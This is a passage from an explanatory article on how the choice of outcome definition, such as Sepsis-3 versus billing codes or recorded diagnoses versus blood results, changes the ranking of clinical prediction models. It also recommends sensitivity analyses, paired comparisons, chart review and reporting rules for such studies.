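- *combined*: the person had a record, a blood result in the disease range, or both
- *measured*: the blood result was in the disease range, among people with no record
- *later diagnosis*: a first record appeared within five years, among people with no record at enrollment

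Every model had the same inputs, drawn from records before enrollment and excluding the blood results. The researchers then scored all the models on people who had no record of the disease and were left out of training, the group a clinic would search for undiagnosed disease. The table gives the number of people with a disease-range result per 1,000 tested if the clinic tests the 10% with the highest scores from the boosted trees.

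| Training label | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Later diagnosis | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anemia than the model trained on blood results. To find one case of anemia, a clinic would need 15 tests with the model trained on diagnoses, 11 with the model trained on blood results and 33 if it tested people at random. The anemia gap grew to 48% when the researchers counted only hemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so borderline results do not explain it.

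Logistic regression gave similar gaps for diabetes (22%) and anemia (21%) but none for kidney disease. This is probably because each training set had only about 500 kidney disease cases under the measured label, too few for a model with 627 inputs. With 115 inputs, the model trained on the recorded label found 17% fewer kidney disease cases than the one trained on the measured label.

The ranking changed when the researchers scored the same anemia models against later diagnoses instead of hemoglobin.

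| Training label | AUROC against hemoglobin at enrollment | AUROC against a diagnosis within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.710 (first) | 0.634 (last) |
| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Later diagnosis | 0.628 (last) | 0.696 (first) |

The first and last models changed places, and the two in the middle kept their order. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the swap, since the measured-label model led the later-diagnosis model by 0.082 when scored against hemoglobin (confidence interval 0.074 to 0.090) and trailed it by 0.062 when scored against later diagnoses (0.057 to 0.067). A team with only later diagnoses to score against, as in many prediction studies, would have chosen the later-diagnosis model, which finds 26% fewer people with current anemia than the best model.

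Against hemoglobin, the measured-label model ranks first by both AUROC and cases found per 1,000 tested. The later-diagnosis model ranks last by AUROC, while the recorded-label model ranks last by cases found, although the confidence intervals for these two models overlap on that measure.

The anemia rankings differ so much because the two evaluation labels apply to mostly different people. About 9,200 participants received their first record of anemia within five years, and only about 15% of them had low hemoglobin at enrollment. The Jaccard index between the two groups, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.11.

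Low overlap between two definitions is not enough to reverse a ranking. The overlap index for diabetes is also low, at about 0.22, yet the measured-label and later-diagnosis models performed almost equally against the blood result (0.680 and 0.677), and the later-diagnosis model was ahead against later diagnoses (0.720 to 0.692). About a third of the people who later received a diabetes diagnosis had HbA1c just below the threshold at enrollment. The patients on whom the definitions disagreed therefore resembled those on whom they agreed, which may be why both models scored them similarly. For kidney disease, the ranking did reverse, but by smaller margins than for anemia.

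A single blood test is not a perfect standard either. Of the 452 participants who had been in the anemia range, still had no recorded diagnosis, and returned for a second test a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. Doctors may also reasonably decide that a slightly low value needs no diagnosis. Within five years, 23% of participants with the mildest anemia had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 54% of those with the most severe. A clinic that wants to know who will need treatment in the coming years could reasonably use later diagnoses as its label, but one that wants to find people who are anemic now could not.

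Researchers rarely have blood results for everyone, so Jeong and colleagues also tried logistic regression with results for a random tenth of the training participants. For anemia, this model found 66 cases per 1,000 people tested, compared with 57 for the model trained on recorded diagnoses and 73 for the model trained with everyone's results. For diabetes and kidney disease, using a tenth of the results brought little or no improvement, presumably because that sample contained so few cases.

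### Rankings that did not change

Rankings were stable in other comparisons. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, boosted trees beat the other two models under every choice of time zero. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that lets researchers define a prediction task once and run it on several public databases of intensive care stays. The paper compared boosted trees with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that processes a patient's data hour by hour, under three definitions of sepsis. The models made hourly predictions of sepsis onset on data from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database MIMIC-III.

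| Definition | Stays with sepsis | AUROC, trees | AUROC, GRU | AUPRC, trees | AUPRC, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, with at least three days of antibiotics | 5.6% | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Sepsis-3, without that requirement | 16.7% | 0.724 | 0.809 | 0.105 | 0.177 |
| Criteria adapted from the older Sepsis-2 | 3.7% | 0.622 | 0.892 | 0.018 | 0.093 |

The GRU ranked first under every definition, and even its lowest AUROC was higher than the trees' highest. But its lead grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and then 0.270 as the definition changed. A hospital deciding whether a neural network is worth the extra trouble would reach different conclusions from the first and last rows.

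The trees also had their best AUROC on the first definition and their worst on the third, while the GRU had the opposite order. How hard a definition is to predict therefore depends on what the model can use. The GRU's lead of 0.270 is unusually large for two methods with the same patients. It may reflect a regularity in how the older criteria mark onset, which only a model that follows the sequence could exploit.

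The size of the lead is uncertain even with the definition fixed. In their main comparison of models, van de Water and colleagues used the first definition on the same database and obtained 0.775 for the trees and 0.836 for the GRU, a lead of 0.061 instead of 0.033. The highest-scoring neural network also differed between databases. On MIMIC-IV, the GRU scored 0.836 and a transformer, another type of neural network, scored 0.800. On data from Amsterdam, the transformer scored 0.807 and the GRU scored 0.797, a difference within the margin of error.

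*A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) compared Sepsis-3 with several definitions based on billing codes in more than 22,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. The code-based definitions mostly agreed on who had sepsis but differed considerably from Sepsis-3. Two of the three algorithms performed better when built on Sepsis-3 than on the other definitions. The training and evaluation labels appear to have changed together, so the result cannot show whether Sepsis-3 produces better models or is simply easier to predict. The third algorithm did not perform better on Sepsis-3, which also suggests that the easiest definition to predict depends on the algorithm.

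Cohen and colleagues retrained every model for each definition, and the benchmark apparently did too, so both sets of stable rankings compare learning methods. A method that makes better use of the data can be expected to do so under most labels. In the UK Biobank comparison, Jeong and colleagues compared finished models that had been trained on different labels and ranked patients differently. A hospital choosing between two commercial sepsis alerts is also comparing finished models, because each vendor has already trained its model on its own label, so evidence that one algorithm usually beats another is of little help in making that choice.

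### Who is selected

Two definitions that give similar performance can still lead a hospital to select different people. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured this for programs with limited places, such as extra care for the patients at highest risk, and compared two sources of disagreement about who gets a place.

The first source of variation is the choice among models that predict the same outcome with almost the same average error but rank patients slightly differently. The researchers took all linear models whose error was within a small tolerance of the best one and calculated which patients would gain or lose a place under at least one of them. The second source is the choice of outcome. They trained one model for each of three reasonable outcomes (total health care costs, the avoidable part of those costs, and the number of active chronic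 illnesses) and then varied the weight given to each model's prediction. Putting 100% of the weight on one outcome is the same as choosing that outcome alone.

The choice among near-equal models could change the selection decision for slightly more than 2% of patients when the outcome was total cost and slightly more than 1% when it was the number of illnesses. The choice of outcome could change the decision for nearly 5%. The paper's formulas divide the first two figures by the number of selected patients and the third by all patients, so the third is only roughly comparable with the others. The choice of outcome did not affect everyone. When the program took the 10% of patients at highest risk, more than half of its places went to the same people whatever the weights.

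This comparison uses an artificial version of the patient records that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. According to Watson-Daniels and colleagues, a large academic hospital in that study used a commercial risk score to automatically identify the top 3% of patients for a coordinated care program. The score predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients in the United States generally incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they have less access to care. At the same score, Black patients were therefore sicker on average than white patients, and the program favored healthier white patients over sicker Black ones. Much of the disparity disappeared when Obermeyer and colleagues predicted avoidable costs or active illnesses instead.

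In the artificial data, the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% accounted for similar shares of most outcomes, with differences of less than five percentage points between models. But the share of Black patients among them differed by more than ten points, which an ordinary comparison of models could easily have missed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues then searched for the weighting of outcomes that would include the most Black patients. It put 95% of the weight on active illnesses, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable costs. This combined model still captured each outcome reasonably well.

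A similar effect appears in the UK Biobank data, and for diabetes it accounts for the whole gain from training on blood results. When the clinic could test only 10% of the people without a record, the model trained on recorded diagnoses selected 26% of the non-white participants for testing, and the model trained on blood results selected 74%. The share of non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes who would be tested rose from 32% to 89%, while for white participants it stayed at 18%. Although the blood results don't depend on doctors' decisions, some of the added cases may not be real, because HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

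For anemia, using the measured label mainly helped men and younger people. It raised the share of undiagnosed cases selected for testing from 12% to 23% among men and from 25% to 43% among people under 55.

### Why published scores cannot settle the ranking

Most published comparisons of sepsis models use AUROCs from different studies, which can mislead, as the results of Cohen and colleagues showed. If one team published model A's AUROC under the broad label (0.76) and another published model B's under the strict label (0.87), B would seem better by 0.11. When both models are scored on the same label, B is either ahead by 0.03 or behind by 0.05, depending on which label is used.

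The choice of patients can mislead in the same way, even when nobody disputes the outcome. Van de Water and colleagues predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, using records from a Swiss hospital. When they excluded stays shorter than 30 hours, the AUROCs of five types of model ranged from 0.840 (logistic regression) to 0.849 (transformer). When they excluded only stays shorter than 24 hours, all five AUROCs rose by 0.032 to 0.034, because the test then included patients who were about to die or go home when the model made its prediction. Logistic regression ranked last both times, but its AUROC of 0.872 with the 24-hour cutoff was higher than any model's with the 30-hour cutoff.

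Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.913. The confidence interval for this average runs from 0.887 to 0.933, but the prediction interval, which covers the AUROCs expected in a new setting, runs from 0.660 to 0.983. A hospital that buys a typical model from this literature could therefore find it either excellent or not much better than a simple bedside score. The heterogeneity index was 99.98%, but it does not show whether the variation between studies comes from the models, the patients or the labels.

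Sorting the studies by definition would not make their results comparable. Lee and colleagues list 32 of the 34 studies as using Sepsis-3, yet the prevalence of sepsis across the studies ranged from 0.15% to 50%. One of those 32 appeared in 2015, a year before Sepsis-3 was published, so its listed definition cannot be right. Among the seven studies that used only MIMIC-III, all listed as using Sepsis-3, the number of patients ranged from 142 to 91,445, the warning time from 1 to 24 hours, and the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.982. The pooled AUROC was also higher for models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead (0.926) than for those that predicted it within four hours (0.894). Predicting further ahead should be harder, so the difference probably comes from other features of the studies. Lee and colleagues also do not regard the results as directly comparable.

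The emergency department review has the same difficulty. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) pooled 98 models from 36 studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.87, with a heterogeneity index of 99.94%. Only 19 of the studies predicted the onset of sepsis, while others predicted death or septic shock. Boosted models had the highest pooled AUROC of any type of algorithm, at 0.90. However, models scored against billing codes reached 0.93, so a type of algorithm tested more often against billing codes would look better for that reason alone. Models with fewer than 20 inputs, and models trained on less than 70% of the available data, also had above-average pooled AUROCs. It is not plausible that removing inputs or training data improves a model, so these differences too must reflect which studies fell into which group.

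A review can rank models more fairly by pooling the differences in performance that each study found when it tested models on the same patients with the same label. Which model performs better may still depend on the label each study used.

In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. They planned to pool results only where at least three studies were comparable in outcome definition, patients, warning time, stage of testing and performance measure. No group of studies qualified, so they did not pool any results. Six studies had sepsis itself as the main outcome, and their definitions included Sepsis-3, billing codes, the older inflammation signs and a stand-in based on quick SOFA. Across the 45 studies, complex machine learning models did not reliably outperform ordinary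 regression. Only nine studies examined calibration and seven reported net benefit or a similar analysis, so readers could compare most of the models only on how well they separate cases from non-cases.

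## Which sensitivity analyses to report before comparing models

A team that compares two models on its own data has the scores and the records, so it can change its choices about the outcome, the patients and the warning time, unlike reviewers such as those who studied sepsis models for abdominal surgery. It can repeat the comparison under another reasonable definition and check whether the same model still performs better. Statisticians call this a *sensitivity analysis* (the term is unrelated to the sensitivity of an alert). The steps below should be done in order, and the first few are much less useful once anyone on the team has seen the results.

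### Decisions to make before seeing any results

The team should first write down what staff will do when the model raises an alert, because that determines which patients should count as cases. If staff will examine the patient and consider antibiotics, the cases should be patients whom earlier treatment could help, and time zero should be early enough for a warning to be useful. A hospital that wants to forecast its Medicare quality results should use SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues note that the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) now underlies a proposed national measure of hospital mortality, so a hospital might want to predict ASE as well.

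The definition that fits the decision becomes the *primary definition*. A team that chooses it after seeing the results can pick whichever definition makes its model look best. Epic's second model had its best AUROC under SEP-1 and its best PPV under Sepsis-3, so its developers could have defended either result as the main one.

Albu and colleagues recommend checking during planning whether the hospital records the data that the definition requires. For example, a hospital whose database does not record when staff took cultures cannot apply Sepsis-3 as written.

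Next, the team should name at least one broader and one stricter alternative outcome definition. Each should change who counts as a case on a point where clinicians disagree. *Association between systemic immune-inflammation index and ICU-acquired infection in critically Ill patients* (Ren, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an index calculated from blood counts was associated with later infection in 5,459 intensive care patients. Under the Sepsis-3 rule for suspected infection, 627 patients counted as infected. To check for mislabeled cases, the researchers also required a positive culture, and 621 patients still qualified. The association held, which they took as evidence that biased labeling was unlikely to explain it.

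Removing six of 627 cases could hardly have changed the result, because it can change the difference in detected cases between two models by at most six. It is also odd that the filter removed so few cases, since many patients whom doctors treat for a suspected infection never have a positive culture. The filter may not have worked as intended. A team should count the cases under each alternative definition during planning, which it can do without looking at any model's scores.

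The protocol should also specify the one measure that will decide the comparison and the rule for wording the conclusion. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to publish protocols in advance and share their code to prevent "performance hacking".

The code is necessary because a written definition leaves too much open. Cohen and colleagues describe their version of Sepsis-3 more fully than most. They required at least two doses of antibiotics within 96 hours, treated doses of the same drug up to two days apart as one course, and measured the SOFA rise from the patient's first recorded score. Another team could follow the published Sepsis-3 definition and make all three choices differently. Cohen and colleagues recommend that publications normally link to the code, and they released their own.

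### Describing the patients each definition selects

For each definition, the team should report the number of cases, the prevalence, a measure of severity such as in-hospital deaths, and a table of how many cases each pair of definitions shares. Readers need the prevalence to interpret PPV and AUPRC. They can use severity and overlap to see whether a new definition added milder cases or selected different patients.

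Printing both counts and percentages lets readers catch errors they couldn't detect from the percentage alone. Dutta and colleagues report 519 deaths among 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases and give the death rate as 14.2%, but 519 is only 8.9% of 5,832. A death rate of 14.2% would mean about 828 deaths. The paper also lists 519 deaths among the SEP-1 cases, where the percentage is correct, so somebody probably copied the count into the wrong place.

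A stricter definition may also leave too few cases to compare the models. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, and add that comparing the calibration of two models often requires more patients.

### Scoring the models

The team should score every model on the same patients against the same label, and repeat this for each definition, so that any difference between the models within one definition comes from the models. It should then rerun the comparison with each definition's own exclusions, such as leaving out patients whose time zero comes soon after arrival. The first run isolates the effect of the label, and the second gives the figures a hospital using that definition would obtain. The difference between the two runs measures how much the exclusions contribute. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the exclusions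 accounted for most of the difference between definitions for two of the three models.

For the remaining steps, suppose the invented hospital's primary definition lies between the strict and the broad one and counts 100 of the 300 disputed patients as cases. Models A and B still raise 1,260 alerts each and agree on most patients.

| Patient group | Patients | Both alert | Only A alerts | Only B alerts | Neither alerts |
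|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cases | 200 | 157 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Added by the primary definition | 100 | 47 | 17 | 3 | 33 |
| Added by the broad definition | 200 | 33 | 53 | 7 | 107 |
| Cases under none | 9,500 | 800 | 150 | 200 | 8,350 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,037 | 223 | 223 | 8,517 |

Under the strict label, model A finds 80% of the 200 cases (95% confidence interval 74.5% to 85.5%) and model B finds 85% (80.1% to 89.9%). The difference, A minus B, is −5.0 percentage points (−8.9 to −1.1), so model B is ahead, even though the models' separate intervals overlap and many readers would take that to mean they are equally good. The two models gave the same answer for 184 of the 200 cases, so most of the uncertainty in one figure is also in the other and cancels when the team subtracts them.

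*Bootstrapping* can produce such an interval. A computer draws 10,000 patients at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, scores both models on that draw and records the difference. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Each draw has to take whole patients, with all their stays and predictions, because two stays by the same person are not independent evidence. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their intervals. Cohen and colleagues published a separate interval for each model, from 100 draws. With so few draws, only two or three determine each end of the interval, so a thousand is safer, as Van Calster and colleagues used in their ovarian cancer example.

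For each definition, the team should report the AUROC, the PPV at a fixed alert rate (so that both models raise the same number of alerts), calibration (preferably as a plot), and net benefit over the range of exchange rates that clinicians accept. The team should also report the AUPRC, mainly because sepsis researchers expect it, and always show the prevalence next to it.

A fixed alert rate keeps the number of flagged patients the same across outcome definitions. Dutta and colleagues instead reported PPV at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. For Sepsis-3 this was a score of 9, which about 42,000 encounters reached. The 6.8% PPV for SEP-1 must come from a higher threshold, since 6.8% of 42,000 is more than the total number of SEP-1 cases. The two PPVs therefore differ partly because the alert flagged different numbers of patients. Van Calster and colleagues also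 object to thresholds chosen this way because they treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. For the ovarian cancer model, researchers instead asked clinicians from several countries and arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%.

If the two vendors trained their models on different labels, that alone will make at least one model look badly calibrated. The team should report calibration both as supplied and after refitting each model's predicted risks to the evaluation label on separate patients, because a hospital could do the same before using the model. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting the predicted risks separately for cases and non-cases. A third curve for the disputed patients would be easy to add and would show whether the two models predict different risks for them.

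### Time zero, treatment orders and training labels

The team should repeat the comparison with at least one other time zero, since moving it by an hour can make a late alert count as early. It should then count only the predictions made before the first culture, antibiotic or lactate order, to check whether either model depends on clinicians having already acted.

Each of these repeats needs its own count of patients and cases. These counts would have let readers check whether Dutta and colleagues' results for the period before the first lactate order came from testing the model on sicker patients.

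When models were trained on different labels, a grid with a row for each training label and a column for each evaluation label makes the comparison clear. Readers should compare the models within a column. Developers usually publish the cells where the training and evaluation labels match, and comparing those can mislead. For two UK Biobank anemia models, one trained on blood results and the other on later diagnoses, the matching cells are 0.710 and 0.696. These scores are close, but each model clearly outperformed the other on the label it was trained on.

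A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial model, so its grid will have one row per product. The vendor should still say which label it used to train the model.

### Reviewing the disputed charts

The steps so far all compare one automatic label with another. To find out which label is closer to the truth, clinicians have to read charts, and the answer depends heavily on which charts they read.

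When an outcome is rare, most of the effort spent reviewing a random sample of records is wasted. Dutta and colleagues checked their queries and definitions on 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew these from all encounters, they should have expected about one Sepsis-3 case. That may be enough to catch a programming mistake but not to estimate an error rate.

When two models raise the same number of alerts, the difference between them comes only from patients flagged by exactly one model. The invented hospital has 446 such patients. Of these, 96 are cases under at least one definition, and reviewers can read all of their charts. The other 350 are cases under none of the definitions, and a sample of 200 is a reasonable start. Two reviewers should read each chart without knowing the scores or which model raised the alert. Suppose they find the following.

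| Patient group | Confirmed, only A alerted | Confirmed, only B alerted | Lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cases | 3 of 3 | 12 of 13 | −9 |
| Added by the primary definition | 10 of 17 | 2 of 3 | +8 |
| Added by the broad definition | 16 of 53 | 2 of 7 | +14 |
| Cases under none | 2 of 100 read, so about 3 of 150 | 3 of 100 read, so about 6 of 200 | −3 |
| Total | | | +10 |

By the reviewers' judgment, model A finds about ten more real cases than model B with the same number of alerts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, where the reviewers confirmed 2 of 100 charts for A and 3 of 100 for B. The true numbers could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 11 of A's 150 patients and from 1 to 17 of B's 200. Model B would lead by about four cases if the true numbers were 0 for A and 17 for B, and model A would lead by about 22 if they were 11 and 1. The team could narrow this range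 by reading the remaining 150 charts.

A comparison of sepsis models should report results under two definitions of a confirmed case, one that includes only the charts both reviewers call sepsis and one that includes every chart that either reviewer calls sepsis. If the same model performs better under both definitions, the reviewers' disagreements do not affect the choice of model.

Reviewers who want to estimate each definition's sensitivity and PPV, and not just identify the better model, also need charts from patients on whom the models agree. They can still sample the disputed groups more heavily, provided they multiply the share of confirmed cases in each group by the group's size before adding the groups together. The largest group then dominates the result. If 2% of the 9,500 patients who meet no definition really had sepsis, the definitions would miss 190 cases, nearly as many as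 the strict definition finds. Comparing two models by chart review is therefore much easier than validating a definition.

### An example table and a rule for the conclusion

The next table shows what the invented team would publish. Vendor A trained its model on the broad label and vendor B on the strict one, so model A's predicted risks add up to 500 cases and model B's to 200. The differences are model A minus model B, with 95% intervals from the standard large-sample formulas. Bootstrapping would give similar intervals. The AUROC and AUPRC use only the one alert threshold. Net benefit is calculated at a threshold of 10% and given in true alerts per 1,000 patients.

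| | Strict | Primary | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (prevalence) | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) | 500 (5%) |
| Deaths in the hospital | 48 (24%) | 60 (20%) | 75 (15%) |
| Cases shared with the primary definition | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference in AUROC | −0.026 (−0.045 to −0.006) | +0.007 (−0.013 to 0.027) | +0.053 (0.034 to 0.071) |
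| Difference in AUPRC | −0.012 (−0.021 to −0.003) | +0.004 (−0.008 to 0.016) | +0.040 (0.026 to 0.054) |
| Difference in PPV at 1,260 alerts, points | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.1) | +0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) | +4.0 (2.6 to 5.3) |
| Difference in net benefit | −1.1 (−2.0 to −0.2) | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.7) | +5.6 (3.6 to 7.5) |

The protocol named net benefit as the deciding measure, so the wording of the conclusion depends on the last row.

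| Interval for the deciding measure | What the team should write |
|---|---|
| Excludes zero in the same direction under every definition | The same model performed better throughout |
| Excludes zero in opposite directions under two definitions | The better model depends on the definition, followed by which model led under which |
| Excludes zero under some definitions and includes it under the others, never in opposite directions | One model led under the definitions named, with no clear difference under the rest |
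| Includes zero under every definition | No clear difference, followed by the intervals |

The invented team would have to write that the better model depends on the definition, with B ahead under the strict one, A ahead under the broad one, and no clear difference under the primary one. The models may still differ under the primary definition, where the interval for the difference in sensitivity (A minus B) runs from −2.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Model A might therefore find 16 more of the 300 cases than model B, or eight fewer. The team should apply the same rule to the repeat analyses with another time zero and before treatment orders, and mention in the conclusion any that change which model is better.

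Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals for performance measures where possible, except for net benefit, where they say the use of intervals has recently been debated. The exception seems reasonable when a hospital has to install one of two equally expensive models, because it should take the one with the higher estimated net benefit however wide the interval. The interval is still useful to a hospital that would have to pay to replace a model it already has.

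### What the reporting guidelines require

Researchers already have several checklists for such studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for reports on clinical prediction models. *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) adds items on routine health records to STROBE, an older checklist for observational studies. The table lists the items that concern outcomes and performance measures.

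| Checklist and item | What authors must report | What they can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 8a | The outcome, its time horizon, how and when they assessed it, and why they chose it | Any second definition |
| TRIPOD+AI 8b, 8c | Who judged the outcome, if it needs judgment, and any blinding | How often the assessors agreed |
| TRIPOD+AI 12e | All performance measures, including those for comparing models | Paired differences |
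| TRIPOD+AI 16 | Any difference in outcome between the development and evaluation data | Results under both outcomes |
| TRIPOD+AI 18c, 18f | Where to find the protocol, or that there is none, and whether the code is available | The protocol and code themselves |
| TRIPOD+AI 20a, 21 | Numbers of patients with and without the outcome | Numbers under other definitions |
| TRIPOD+AI 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | An interval for the difference between models |
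| RECORD 7.1 | Every code and algorithm that defines the outcome, or an explanation | Results under a different list |
| STROBE 12e, 17 | Any sensitivity analyses they did | The sensitivity analyses, if they did none |
| RECORD 19.1 | The implications of misclassification | An estimate of its size |
| RECORD 22.1 | How to access the protocol, data or code | Making them public |

Collins and colleagues describe their items as a minimum and say they do not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so these gaps are partly deliberate. But a team can follow a checklist completely and still publish one AUROC under one definition. Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and Cohen and colleagues followed RECORD, and both teams scored several definitions, which their checklists did not require.

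Reviewers use a different kind of tool to judge how far they can trust a published result. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 18 questions about the evaluation of a model, in four domains, one of which is the outcome. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, describes this domain as covering how researchers defined, measured and timed the outcome. Reviewers also rate whether the outcome suits their own purpose, which is similar to choosing a primary definition based on the decision. Even if the outcome is rated well, reviewers cannot calculate the result under another definition without the data.

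Van Calster and colleagues cover performance measures much more thoroughly than the checklists do. They assess 32 measures and recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks. They call head-to-head comparisons on the same patients particularly important and warn against comparing models across datasets. However, they do not discuss how to compare models when experts dispute the outcome label.

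Checklists also have a limited effect on how authors report their studies. *The reporting of studies using routinely collected health data was often insufficient* examined studies published in 2012, before RECORD existed. Of 44 studies that needed codes or algorithms to define their research question, nine reported them all adequately. Reporting may have improved since then. *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials* now requires authors to report how accurate and complete the outcome data are when a trial takes its outcomes from routine records. That item would suit prediction studies too.

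### Objections to reporting several definitions

Using more definitions gives researchers more chances to find a favorable result. Three definitions, three time zeros, two sets of exclusions and five measures make 90 comparisons, and a weak model will come out ahead in some of them. The protocol is the main protection, because it fixes one deciding measure and requires the team to publish every column. The wording rule also helps, because a model can be called better only if it leads under every definition, which gets harder with each one added. A team that reports one definition has the same freedom to choose, but readers never see the alternatives it tried. Protocols are weaker protection in studies of existing records, because nobody can prove that the researchers hadn't seen the data before writing the protocol.

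Most hospitals cannot review every chart, but the review in the example covered only 296. At half an hour per chart for each of two reviewers, that takes about 300 hours of clinicians' time, which is a substantial burden but a small one compared with running the wrong alert in a hospital for years. A random sample of the same size would have included only about 13 of the 446 patients on whom the comparison depends. Teams with less time can start with the 96 charts that at least one definition counts as cases.

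The most serious objection to reporting several outcome definitions is that the field should agree on one. Cohen and colleagues want clinicians and machine learning researchers to establish a single standard for each outcome, in a form that a computer can extract from hospital records. Their results partly support this. Their three models ranked the same under every time zero, so a single standard would have given the same ranking, and it would have prevented the misleading comparison between papers that they warn about.

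Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to evaluate a model under several definitions because research, surveillance and hospital quality reporting each use a different one, and no single definition could serve all three.

Agreeing on a named outcome definition would not be enough to make models comparable. Dutta and colleagues compare their results with those of two other models that also used Sepsis-3. The share of patients with sepsis was 2.9% in their study and 5.6% and 9.7% in the other two, and they conclude that differences between the patients make direct comparison difficult. A standard would also have to fix the code, the exclusions and time zero. It would need regular revision, because SOFA-2 has been introduced and an update to the Adult Sepsis Event has been proposed.

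There is also no obvious candidate for the standard. Cohen and colleagues lean toward using the SOFA rise as time zero, but they see drawbacks in the score and do not recommend any of the definitions they tested. If the field adopted a flawed label, every team would favor the models that best reproduce its flaws, and no one could tell from the published results.

The two proposals are compatible, however. The field could agree on one public implementation of the outcome, with code, and every team could report performance under it in an extra column, whatever its primary definition. Readers could then use that column to compare models across papers and the other columns to choose a model for their own hospital.
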